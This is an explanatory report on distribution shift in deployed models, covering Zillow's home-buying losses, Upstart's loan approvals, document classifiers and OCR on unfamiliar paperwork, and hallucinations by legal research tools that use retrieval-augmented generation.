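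These expected losses were also forecasts, and they proved too high. In its February letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million, because houses had resold for more than it expected. It had sold 8,353 homes in the quarter, rather than the roughly 5,000 it had planned. It put the total write-down for both quarters at $405 million, slightly more than the sum of the two quarterly figures. Zillow still lost an average of $24,738, before interest, on each house it sold in the fourth quarter.

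### Renovations, growth targets and the decision to close

*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. The bank concluded that Zillow had overpaid so heavily in some cities that even a mild cooling of the market would hurt it. The sample left out houses that Zillow had bought cheaply and resold quickly, so it probably makes Zillow's pricing look worse than it was. High purchase prices also do not show whether the cause was a bad forecast or a decision to grow, so they cannot establish that the algorithm alone was to blame.

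Renovation delays also increased Zillow's price risk. Zillow admitted that it had overestimated how fast it could expand its operations while the whole industry was short of renovation workers. The resulting backlog pushed sales from the third quarter into the fourth. If a forecast assumes that prices will rise 1.5% a month and they rise only 0.5%, the forecast for a $400,000 house is about $12,000 too high after three months and $25,000 too high after six, so a renovation delay can double the cost of a forecasting error. Although the house has gained value in both cases, a company that paid a price based on the forecast has not made money.

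Zillow also increased its exposure to forecast errors by buying homes faster while, by its own account, its forecasts were failing to keep up with the market. By the end of September it had 6,648 more homes than in June. If those additional homes cost about as much as the homes it was selling, Zillow had another $2.6 billion at risk, and every 1% error in the forecast would cost it $26 million.

A failed model did not force Zillow to close the service, either. Barton told analysts that the company could solve its operational problems and, in most markets, its forecasting problems. He saw no solution to the amount of capital it would have to risk at 10 or 20 times its current size, which he considered necessary for steady profits. He also said that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted an offer and that some of the others were annoyed. A company more willing to take risks might have corrected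 the forecasts and kept the service open.

### Which offers the sellers accept

Even a model whose errors average out to zero can make a buyer overpay, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Economists call this adverse selection. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied how it affects iBuyers in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* They found that a simple hedonic model, which adds up the value of features such as size, age and location, explains iBuyers' prices well. Such a model misses things that the owner knows about but that are hard to record, like damp in a cellar or noise from next door.

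Suppose a buyer uses a formula to make offers on three houses, each worth $400,000. The first has a new kitchen that the formula misses, so the offer is $376,000. The formula values the second correctly, so the offer is $400,000. The third has damp, which the formula also misses, so the offer is $424,000. The average offer is $400,000, and a test on all three houses would find no bias. But owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the offers of $400,000 and $424,000, so the buyer overpays by an average of $12,000 on the two houses it buys.

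If the market then falls 2% without the buyer noticing, each house is worth $392,000. The same two owners accept, and the average overpayment rises to $20,000. The result is the same if the market falls after the purchase, though neither side could have known about the fall at the time of the sale.

| | Steady market | Unnoticed 2% fall | Unnoticed 2% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each house | $400,000 | $392,000 | $408,000 |
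| Average error of all offers | None | $8,000 too high | $8,000 too low |
| Offers accepted | $400,000 and $424,000 | $400,000 and $424,000 | $424,000 |
| Average overpayment on accepted offers | $12,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit if sellers give up $20,000 for speed | $8,000 | None | $4,000 |

In the column for a rising market, the offers are too low on average, but the buyer still overpays because only the owner of the damp house accepts. If prices rise after the purchase instead, the buyer keeps the whole gain, which can hide the cost of this selection for as long as prices climb.

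The bottom row assumes that every seller will accept 5% less for a quick sale and that the buyer lowers every offer by that much. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers earn a spread of about 5% between buying and selling prices, or $20,000 on a $400,000 house. Adverse selection costs the buyer $12,000 of that even in a steady market, and an unnoticed 2% fall in prices costs the other $8,000. The buyer still has to pay for renovation and interest.

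In general, the buyer's average error on its purchases is

E[offer − value | seller accepts]

while a test on past sales measures E[offer − value] over all houses. The second can be zero while the first is large. The gap is a kind of distribution shift that the buyer creates by making offers.

The gap can widen when few sellers accept. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and sellers accept only the most generous 10% of offers. The accepted offers would then be about 8.8% higher than the average offer on equally good houses, or $35,000 on a $400,000 house. The real difference must be smaller, since owners also accept for other reasons, such as a new job elsewhere or a dislike of viewings. But the example shows why a company should not treat the owners who accept as typical.

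A buyer can protect itself by offering less, which loses more sellers, or by inspecting each house more carefully, which takes longer. Stanford's business school says the study attributes the difficulty of the business to this conflict between speed and accuracy. iBuyers tend to operate where houses are easy to sell and to price by formula. According to a Columbia Business School article by one of the study's authors, a valuation error of just over 5% can attract enough owners of problem houses to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. That threshold comes from a calibrated economic model and depends on its assumptions.

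### How much of Zillow's loss adverse selection explains

The study used data from 2013 to 2018, so it supports the mechanism but cannot measure its effect on Zillow in 2021. Adverse selection alone also cannot explain the swing, because sellers knew more than Zillow about their own houses in the second quarter too, when Zillow made an unusually large profit. The growth of house prices had changed. Selection probably thinned the margin, so a smaller change in the market was enough to eliminate it.

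There is good evidence that the market changed and that Zillow's results then got worse. It is less clear that a better model or an experienced buyer would have avoided the loss. Zillow's managers were watching prices closely in November 2021, but they still predicted fourth-quarter write-downs more than twice as large as the actual ones. Cautious accounting may explain part of the error, and faster renovations helped sales. Still, the error suggests that some of the trouble came from the market being unpredictable. A better forecast can't remove that risk, but a company can reduce its exposure by holding fewer houses.

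### Upstart's stricter lending in 2025

A lender waits even longer than a house buyer to find out whether its decision was right, because borrowers take years to repay. It can react sooner if its model responds to signs of economic stress before borrowers default. Upstart's models do this, and in the summer of 2025 they approved fewer applicants and set higher interest rates.

Upstart's conversion rate, the share of applications that ended in a loan, fell from 23.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 20.6% in the third. In the *UPST Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management said the models had "responded to macroeconomic signals". The Upstart Macro Index, an economic indicator the company publishes, had risen modestly in July and August. Upstart (2025) called the rise only a "speed bump" and said the index was returning to lower levels.

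It is less clear whether Upstart admitted to an overreaction. American Banker's headline was *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. A version of the article by Pape opens with AI-generated summary points, reviewed by editors, and one of them attributes "overreacting" to Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive. But in the company's press release, Upstart (2025) quotes Girouard as saying that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, told investors that the model was meant to respond quickly and precisely to economic changes, and that it had tightened while certain risk signals were high.

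Upstart made 428,056 loans in the quarter, which at a conversion rate of 20.6% implies about 2.08 million applications. At the previous quarter's rate, the same number of applications would have produced about 497,000 loans. The additional 69,000 loans, at the average size of roughly $6,800, would have added about $465 million of lending. Analysts had expected $3.3 billion of lending and Upstart reported $2.9 billion, so the lower conversion rate is enough to account for the whole shortfall. The share price fell 14.8%. Lending was still up 80% from a year earlier, when the conversion rate was 16.3%.

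This calculation holds only if the applicants were as creditworthy as before, and they may not have been. Applications rose by more than 30% in one quarter. If the new applicants were riskier on average, conversion would have dropped even if the models had made no adjustment for the economy. Higher interest rates also deterred some approved borrowers, so the drop was not due to refusals alone.

A fading signal also doesn't prove that the models were too strict. Because of selective labels, Upstart cannot check how the people it turned away would have repaid. It could partly answer the question by comparing borrowers who barely qualified before the tightening with similar borrowers who barely qualified after it. If the earlier group repays as well as the models predicted before the tightening, the extra caution was probably unnecessary.

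According to Zacks' *Upstart's AI Lending*, Upstart planned to refine its models' calibration so that conversion would vary less. The plan is consistent with the charge of overreaction but does not prove it, because a lender might want steadier volumes for its investors and partners even if each tightening were justified.

### Reacting too slowly and too strongly

A simple updating formula shows why the two companies' problems are hard to avoid together. Suppose a lender revises its estimate of the default rate every month:

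new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest observation

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the estimate responds to new data. Suppose observed defaults jump by D percentage points and stay there for k months. The estimate has then moved by D × (1 − (1 − a)^k) and still has D × (1 − a)^k to go. If the rise is permanent, the lender's error is the remaining distance. If the rise was temporary and defaults now return to normal, the error is the distance already moved, so the two possible errors always add up to D.

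For a rise of two percentage points that has lasted two months, the errors are:

| Weight on the latest month (a) | Error if the rise is permanent | Error if the rise was a blip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 points | 0.38 points |
| 0.3 | 0.98 points | 1.02 points |
| 0.5 | 0.50 points | 1.50 points |

No value of a reduces both errors. If p is the probability that the rise is permanent, and the loss from an error grows with its square, the best estimate moves by p × D. A lender that thinks the odds are even should therefore move its estimate by one point, which is roughly what a weight of 0.3 does. Neither Zillow nor Upstart used a formula this simple, and a model with more signals may be better at telling a lasting change from a temporary one. But p still has to be estimated, and past data are little help when the shock is of a new kind.

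Reacting too slowly to a market change and reacting too strongly rarely cost the same. An iBuyer that reacts too slowly to a slowdown has to sell houses at a loss. If it reacts too strongly, sellers refuse its offers and it only loses business. A lender that is too cautious makes fewer loans within weeks, while the defaults from being too optimistic arrive later. Managers who judge a model by this quarter's volume will therefore tend to find it too strict.

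### Banks' models in the pandemic

The pandemic tested many lenders' models at the same time. A Bank of England survey from August 2020 covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of them, or roughly nine banks, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*).

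Bholat and colleagues think the likely reason was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Older kinds of model also needed recalibration, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. Forbearance can cause a model that reacts strongly to unemployment to predict too many defaults in the short run, even when the unemployment figures are correct. In the earlier data, job losses tended to lead to missed payments, but under forbearance borrowers who lose their jobs can pause their payments by agreement.

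The survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large, not how much accuracy or money was lost, and a bank that was not checking its models closely might have reported no problem. Half of the banks said the technology had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* concluded that banks needed to check their models more continuously.

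### A system that nobody was watching

Gorman (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a forecasting and planning system he built for an unnamed company. He set it up using data from several years of fairly stable demand and costs. In its first year, management's audit found savings of more than 20 times the development cost. Then a recession reduced demand, and the system kept forecasting as if demand had not fallen.

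The forecasts fed a second program that decided how to use the company's capacity. It allowed for uncertainty using the sizes of past forecasting errors, at a time when forecasts had been as likely to be too high as too low. In the recession, nearly all of them were too high. The program also treated capacity as scarce, although the company now had plenty, and calculated profit using contract terms that the company had since renegotiated. It therefore overvalued production capacity, and nobody was tracking the forecasts closely enough to notice.

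Users noticed that the recommendations looked wrong but could not work out why. The company had let Gorman go months earlier to save money, and two years of added features had made the system hard to understand. The company shut the system down and went back to its old rules of thumb. Gorman believes that early attention would have prevented the failure. This is plausible because a run of forecasts that are all too high is easy to spot. But he developed the system, and he recommends keeping the original developer on a retainer. He gives no figures for how well the rules of thumb worked in the recession, so it is unclear whether the company was better off without the system.

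## Sorting and reading documents: classifiers tested on new kinds of paperwork

Paperwork changes less visibly than house prices or interest rates. A supplier redesigns its invoice, or a form that used to come by post arrives as a PDF. The information is still on the page and a clerk hardly notices, but a system trained on the old paperwork may file the page under the wrong type or copy the wrong number from it.

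### From paper to database

A typical document-processing system works in five steps:

1. A scanner or camera turns the page into an image.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into text and usually records where each word stands.
3. A classifier decides what type of document it is, such as an invoice or a letter.
4. An extractor picks out the fields that the office wants from that type, such as the supplier, date and total.
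5. The system writes these values into a database, where other software uses them, for instance to pay the bill.

Each step depends on the one before it. If the scan cuts off the right margin, OCR cannot read the amounts printed there. If the classifier mislabels an invoice as a letter, the extractor does not search for a total. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that missed regions and wrong layout labels can affect later steps, and that systems built from separate parts have difficulty correcting these errors across the whole page.

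Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how much classification depends on OCR. They trained the same classifiers twice on a large archive of scanned pages, once with text from the open-source program Tesseract and once with text from Amazon's Textract. BERT, a language model that reads only the text, sorted 86.7% of the test pages correctly with Tesseract and 92.5% with Textract. Across four models, Textract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The simplest model improved most because it only counts words and cannot use context to make up for garbled ones.

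Which extractor works best can also depend on OCR. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested five small open language models on forms and receipts, using clean text and the output of three OCR programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that led on clean text lost its lead on OCR text. An office that tests extractors only on clean samples may therefore choose the wrong one for its scans.

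Errors also add up within a document. A system that gets each field right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 12 fields of an invoice right only 78% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a much wider gap between field-level and whole-document results on 750 documents with standard templates. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.928, which combines the share of extracted values that were right with the share of required values that the model found, but its accuracy on whole documents was 41.7%.

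### New documents for old classifiers

Researchers usually test document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, an archive of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, including invoices, letters, memos and résumés. The pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and none dates from after 2006. Developers train on 320,000 pages and keep 40,000 for the final test. The best published accuracy is 98.8%.

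In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) took models trained on this archive and tested them on documents from elsewhere. They collected 1,002 documents that belong to 12 of the 16 categories, and 3,415 that fit none of the 16, such as court filings, sheet music and schedules. (Larson and Leach, in their 2026 audit, counted 2,915 in the second set.) The documents came from web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository of mostly government and legal files. Many had never been on paper, and few had anything to do with tobacco.

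The last two columns of the table give AUROC, which here is the chance that a model is more confident about a random document of a known type than about a random document of no known type.

| Model | Accuracy on the archive | Accuracy on new documents | Loss in points | AUROC, archive against no known type | AUROC, new documents against no known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 23.7 | 0.881 | 0.649 |
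| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 30.2 | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 26.9 | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 31.8 | 0.871 | 0.620 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 0.842 | 0.620 |
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 14.7 | 0.894 | 0.728 |

LayoutLMv2 uses the words and their positions as well as the image, while the other five models use only the image. Its low starting score probably comes from the OCR engine. Its developers reported 95.3% on the archive with a Microsoft engine, while Larson and colleagues used Tesseract.

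The losses varied widely by category. Every model sorted at least 92% of the new scientific publications correctly, but none correctly sorted more than 41% of the product and material specifications. An office that receives few specifications and little handwriting would therefore see smaller losses. Larson and colleagues also tested whether the models did worse because the new documents lacked the grain of old scans. Adding artificial scanner noise made little difference to most models and lowered DiT's accuracy by eight points.

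### Confidence on documents of no known type

A classifier with 16 categories has to put sheet music in one of them. It calculates a score z for each category and turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), summed over all 16 categories

Suppose a page scores 5 for "invoice" and 0 for each of the other 15 categories. The model's confidence that it is an invoice is e⁵/(e⁵ + 15), or 148.4/163.4, which is 91%. If the page scores −5 for "invoice" and −10 for each of the others, the confidence is still 91%. Only the differences between scores matter, so a page that resembles none of the categories can still get a confident label.

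In the audit by Larson and Leach, nine models trained on the archive had an average confidence of 82% to 93% on documents that belonged to no category. This overlaps with their average of 88% to 99% on new documents of known types. Larson and colleagues had also tried the energy score, log Σ e^(zⱼ), which, unlike confidence, falls when all the scores are low, but it separated the two sets of new documents only slightly better.

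The models appeared to separate known from unknown types better when the known documents came from the archive, with AUROC between 0.84 and 0.89. Larson and Leach think that image models give high confidence scores to pages that look like old tobacco scans, which helps only when the known documents are such scans. Models that read the text were nearly as good at telling known from unknown types among new documents, but still not good enough. With the threshold set to accept 95% of new documents of known types, the best of 13 models also accepted 59.5% of those that fit none of the known types. An office using that model would send about 60 of every 100 such documents to the extractor under a false label.

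### Wrong labels and duplicates in the archive

The 90% baseline is also flawed. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages for Larson and Leach. They found that about 10.5% had a wrong label, fitted no category or fitted more than one. The rate was 31% for pages labelled as letters, many of which were memos, and 1.5% for résumés. A separate computer search found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. The figure was 82% for specifications, which makes the models' poor results on new specifications less surprising.

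Duplicates raise a model's score, but wrong labels can lower it, because a model loses credit for sorting a mislabelled page correctly. Larson and Leach corrected the labels, left the duplicates out of the test and erased some identification stamps (described below). The 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher on the archive than before. The original baseline was therefore roughly right, and an inflated test score cannot explain losses of 15 to 33 points.

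Wrong labels did more damage on the new documents. The table shows how far each model's accuracy there fell short of its accuracy on the archive, before and after the repairs:

| Model | What it uses | Gap before repairs | Gap after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 27.9 points | 20.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | Image | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |
| DiT | Image | 21.6 points | 10.1 points |
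| BERT | Text | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions and image | 11.1 points | 0.4 points |

Almost all of LayoutLMv3's improvement came from handwritten pages. It recognised at most 31% of the new handwritten pages when trained on the original labels, and 93% when trained on corrected ones. Bad labels therefore caused most of the apparent failure on unfamiliar documents. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit of correcting the labels, because the new documents follow the same category definitions that Larson and Leach used to correct the archive.

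The image models still had a gap of 10 to 20 points, and here distribution shift is a good explanation, because the new documents were not especially hard. SigLIP 2, a general model for matching images with descriptions, had never trained on the archive, yet it sorted 93.1% of the new documents correctly, more than any image model trained on the archive. It sorted only 54% of the archive's documents correctly.

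### Shortcuts and page layout

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers the problem in general. Page layout can easily become such a cue. If most invoices in an archive have a ruled table under a letterhead, an image model can do well by detecting that layout. It will then miss an invoice without ruled lines and may classify a printed schedule as an invoice.

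The audit offers some support for this explanation. With the original labels, image models did 22 to 28 points worse on new documents than on the archive, while the two models that read only text did 4 to 6 points worse. Redesigning a page changes its appearance much more than its wording. But the text models had also learned from a lot of general text beforehand, which may explain part of their advantage.

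Larson and Leach directly measured another shortcut, the identification numbers that the parties stamped on pages during the lawsuits. In a large sample, 92% had one, and documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. A program that received only details of the stamps sorted 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. When the researchers erased the stamps, the accuracy of Donut, a model that works from the page image, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

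Image models trained without stamps and with corrected labels did 1.4 to 3.3 points worse on the new documents, which have no such stamps. The stamps helped models on the archive but do not explain the failures on new documents, so layout and general appearance are the likelier causes.

### Equal scores, different rules

Suppose one classifier recognises invoices by their layout and another by phrases such as "amount due". If every invoice in the archive has both the usual layout and phrases, the two classifiers get the same test score, and the training data do not determine which rule a model will learn. This is called underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat it as a general problem for machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

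In the audit, DiT and the text model RoBERTa scored almost the same on the archive, at 92.8% and 92.5%. On new documents, DiT scored 71.2% and RoBERTa 88.8%. This DiT was newly trained and did worse than the copy tested in 2022. An office that chose DiT for its slightly better test score would have had about two and a half times as many errors on documents like these as with RoBERTa.

Even models of the same design can differ in how accurately they classify new documents. Larson and Leach trained three copies of LayoutLMv3 on the original labels, varying only the random starting conditions. The copies averaged 94.8% accuracy on the archive, but their accuracy on new handwritten pages ranged from 16% to 31%.

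### One invoice with a moved total

Suppose a plumbing supplier has always printed the total at the bottom right of its invoices. Its new design puts "Amount due €1,210.00" in a box at the top, and the bottom right now shows what the customer has spent this year, €3,480.00.

The scan is clean and OCR reads every figure correctly. A classifier that relies on layout might misclassify the page as an account statement, but suppose it correctly labels it an invoice. The extractor was trained on thousands of old invoices in which the total was the last amount in the right-hand column, so it returns €3,480.00. The database accepts the value because it is a number in the correct format, and the payment software then transfers €2,270 too much.

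The mistake isn't visible in the database record. The system could catch it by also extracting the price before tax (€1,000) and the 21% tax (€210) and checking that they add up to the total. A clerk would find the right amount in seconds, so the extractor is brittle. The change is a covariate shift because only the mix of pages is new.

*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) cites an older study of synthetic Spanish electricity invoices, in which the best classifier reached a precision of 91.86% on templates from its training set and 67.20% on new ones. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, so wrong values rose from about 8 in 100 to about 33 in 100. An average over familiar suppliers would not show this drop, and *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) recommends separate scores for suppliers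 whose templates the system has never seen.

A language model can look for the words "amount due" wherever they appear on an invoice. Gómez and Sánchez gave two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, three sample invoices and tested them on invoices with other templates. The best F1 scores were 97.6% and 96.1%. But the text was taken directly from PDFs, so the test did not include OCR errors. The invoices also came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen templates in training that were missing from the prompt.

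### What current models still get wrong

Moved fields and unfamiliar templates now cause much less trouble than they used to, though training on similar documents still helps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a small open model trained on 2,998 documents reached an F1 score of 0.985 on 750 test documents, compared with 0.928 for GPT-5. Rare and awkward documents remain a problem. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) uses synthetic documents modelled on difficult real ones, and every extractor tested had trouble with them. Because these documents were made hard on purpose, the result gives little indication of how often an office would meet one.

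Poor images still reduce accuracy. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on clean pages, digitally degraded copies and real-world images of the same pages. Average scores fell by 3.3 points on the degraded copies and 11.6 points on the real-world images, so a test using only digital degradation would have revealed less than a third of the loss. The best model averaged 79.7 out of 100 across the three versions. In *DocPTBench* (2025), specialised document readers performed about 25% worse on average on photographed pages. The paper attributes the drop to layout software that relies on text sitting in neat rectangles, which it does not do on a curled page.

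Handwriting is even harder. The best of 18 models in *WildHandBench* (2026) scored 71.85% on a mixture of handwritten text, tables and formulas. Reading only a few handwritten words on an office form is an easier task.

Long tables cause a different kind of failure. *ExtractBench* (July 2026), a benchmark of business documents, found that more than half of the systems scored above 90% on short documents. On long ones, commercial models that read the document in one pass scored below 40%, mostly because they stopped early and left out the remaining records. Systems that worked through the document in stages did far better. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 scored 88.1%, and LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored 94.4%.

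Another benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), had appeared in February. The models it tested produced no valid output for financial reports with 369 fields. The amount of output required predicted failure better than document length did. A model that fails because it has to write too much could fail even on a familiar report, so distribution shift is not the obvious explanation. Splitting the task into parts is a more promising remedy than collecting new training documents.

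### Plausible values that are not on the page

Older OCR programs tend to turn a smudged word into nonsense, such as "Jon5on". Vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it, can replace the word with one that makes sense. Bayes' theorem shows why:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

Suppose a customer is called Jonson and the scan is poor. The smudged image is four times as likely if the name is Jonson as if it is Johnson, but Johnson is 50 times as common in the training text. The odds then favour Johnson by 12.5 to 1. On a clean scan, the image might be 1,000 times as likely if the name is Jonson, and the odds would favour the correct name by 20 to 1. Training rewards a model for behaving in a similar way, although the model does not perform this calculation explicitly. The risk of a misreading is therefore highest when a poor image contains an unusual name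 or amount.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested whether models guess at text instead of reading it by altering characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. All five vision-language models moved further from the displayed text than either traditional OCR system. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that better benchmark scores may partly reflect skill at predicting language. Many benchmarks consist mostly of clean, modern pages, where guessing and reading usually produce the same text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) adds that common benchmarks do not test whether a model copies a mistake in the original or silently corrects it.

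For an office, a plausible error can be worse than nonsense. If an invoice for €1,210.00 is misread as "€1,2l0.O0", with letters among the digits, a format check will reject it, but the check will accept "€1,270.00". It is less clear how often plausible errors occur with modern invoices, because the best comparisons with older OCR use historical or scholarly texts. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) comes closer to office work by testing models on blurred or partly covered identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. A small model trained to avoid unsupported readings beat GPT-4o by about 28 points at answering without inventing anything, which suggests that training can reduce the problem.

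Some models refuse to transcribe writing that is too hard to read, while others return text anyway. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused 5 of 2,465 images for this reason, and the researchers found that those five would be unusually hard even for a fluent reader. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned text for every image, so no refusal would have warned a clerk about those five. InternVL3.5-8B wrote fluent Urdu that had nothing to do with the page.

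## Legal research assistants and asylum case summaries

A wrong legal answer takes longer to catch than a misread invoice, which a clerk can check against the page in seconds. This is because the answer may cite a real judgment that does not support it, or one that a later court has overruled. Language models make both mistakes and sometimes cite judgments that do not exist. Lawyers and researchers call such errors hallucinations. Legal publishers have tried to prevent them by connecting language models to their databases, and the UK Home Office has piloted related tools for asylum claims.

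### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to answer from, so that it does not have to rely on its training alone. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Software converts each passage in the database into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A lawyer types a question, and the software converts that into an embedding too.
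3. A search program picks the passages closest to the question.
4. The system puts these passages into the model's prompt, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In principle, RAG is a good defence against concept drift, because when a court changes the law, the publisher can add the new judgment to the database the same day without retraining the model. But the similarity formula doesn't account for whether a passage is still good law or applies in the right state.

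In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested American legal research tools in spring 2024 and found that they failed in several ways. Sometimes the search found the wrong document. Lexis+ AI, from the publisher LexisNexis, answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" using a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. At other times the document was out of date. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a decision that had let police search a car for a driver's papers, as current law and cited the case that overruled it as support.

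A model can also misread the right document. AI-Assisted Research, a tool on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw platform, attributed a defendant company's promise to a court. Other errors start with a false premise in the question. When the team asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI returned a real order by another judge. The order probably looked like a close match because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

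### The test of legal research tools

The team prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that it could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. It used them to test Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, it also tested GPT-4 without a database. The team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

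An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement, or if it cited a source that did not support it. Refusals, and correct answers without sources, counted as incomplete. Lawyers on the team graded the answers by hand. Another grader regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

The table gives the share of hallucinated answers for each type of question, calculated from the study's counts. The last two rows cover all 202 questions.

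| Type of question | Number | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 43% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 49% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| False premise | 22 | 9% | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Facts about a case, such as its year | 30 | 57% | 3% | 13% | 17% |
| All questions | 202 | 43% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
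| Incomplete answers | | 8% | 18% | 63% | 25% |
| Correct and properly sourced | | 49% | 65% | 20% | 42% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low error rate mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. Of its 74 complete answers, 46% contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for AI-Assisted Research and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

AI-Assisted Research also produced the longest answers, averaging about 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the Lexis+ AI rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at 350 words. Length could explain a little under half of the difference between the two tools' rates.

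The worst result for RAG came on twenty of the easiest questions, which asked for well-established rules such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of them and AI-Assisted Research on nine. Many web pages and textbooks explain these rules, so distribution shift is an unlikely cause. The long answers may have contributed, and search results may have distracted the model from rules it could have stated without them.

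### A question on which the law had changed

One question was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The Supreme Court set this standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, and for thirty years American courts used it to judge restrictions on abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. In 2022 the court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The usual test is now rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy. The right answer therefore changed in 2022, a clear case of concept drift.

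Old material greatly outnumbers new after such a change. Suppose a database has 500 passages that apply the old standard and 50 that explain its end, all equally similar to the question. A search that picks ten passages effectively at random will miss all 50 of the newer ones 38% of the time.

Ask Practical Law AI's search found more relevant sources, but the system still gave the old answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) note in the study's preprint that it cited three articles, all of which discussed the reversal of *Casey*. One had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the earlier abortion ruling, in its title. Drift explains why so much training text supports the old rule. But the system had found the new rule, so the model also failed to use what it was given, unless it received only extracts that left out the change.

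In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI also relied on the old standard. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, for its description of *Casey*. Legal publishers mark cases that later courts have rejected, but *Reynolds* had a positive mark. The marks apply to whole cases, so a case with a positive mark can still describe a rule that no longer holds.

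Several Westlaw answers contained statements from overruled cases with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then removed the citation because the case had a red flag. If so, the lawyer gets an outdated rule without the flagged citation that would have warned them.

### How many of the errors came from changed law

Eleven of the 202 questions concerned law that a federal appeals court had recently changed. All four systems did worse on them than on the rest:

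| | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, changed law (11 questions) | 82% | 27% | 27% | 55% |
| Hallucinated, all others (191 questions) | 41% | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| Share of all errors that came from changed law | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Concept drift would produce this result, but eleven questions are very few. The 95% confidence interval for AI-Assisted Research runs from 28% to 79%, which includes its rate on the other questions. The agreement between the four systems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same eleven questions, which may just be hard. No lawyers took the test, so the systems' results can't be compared with those of professionals.

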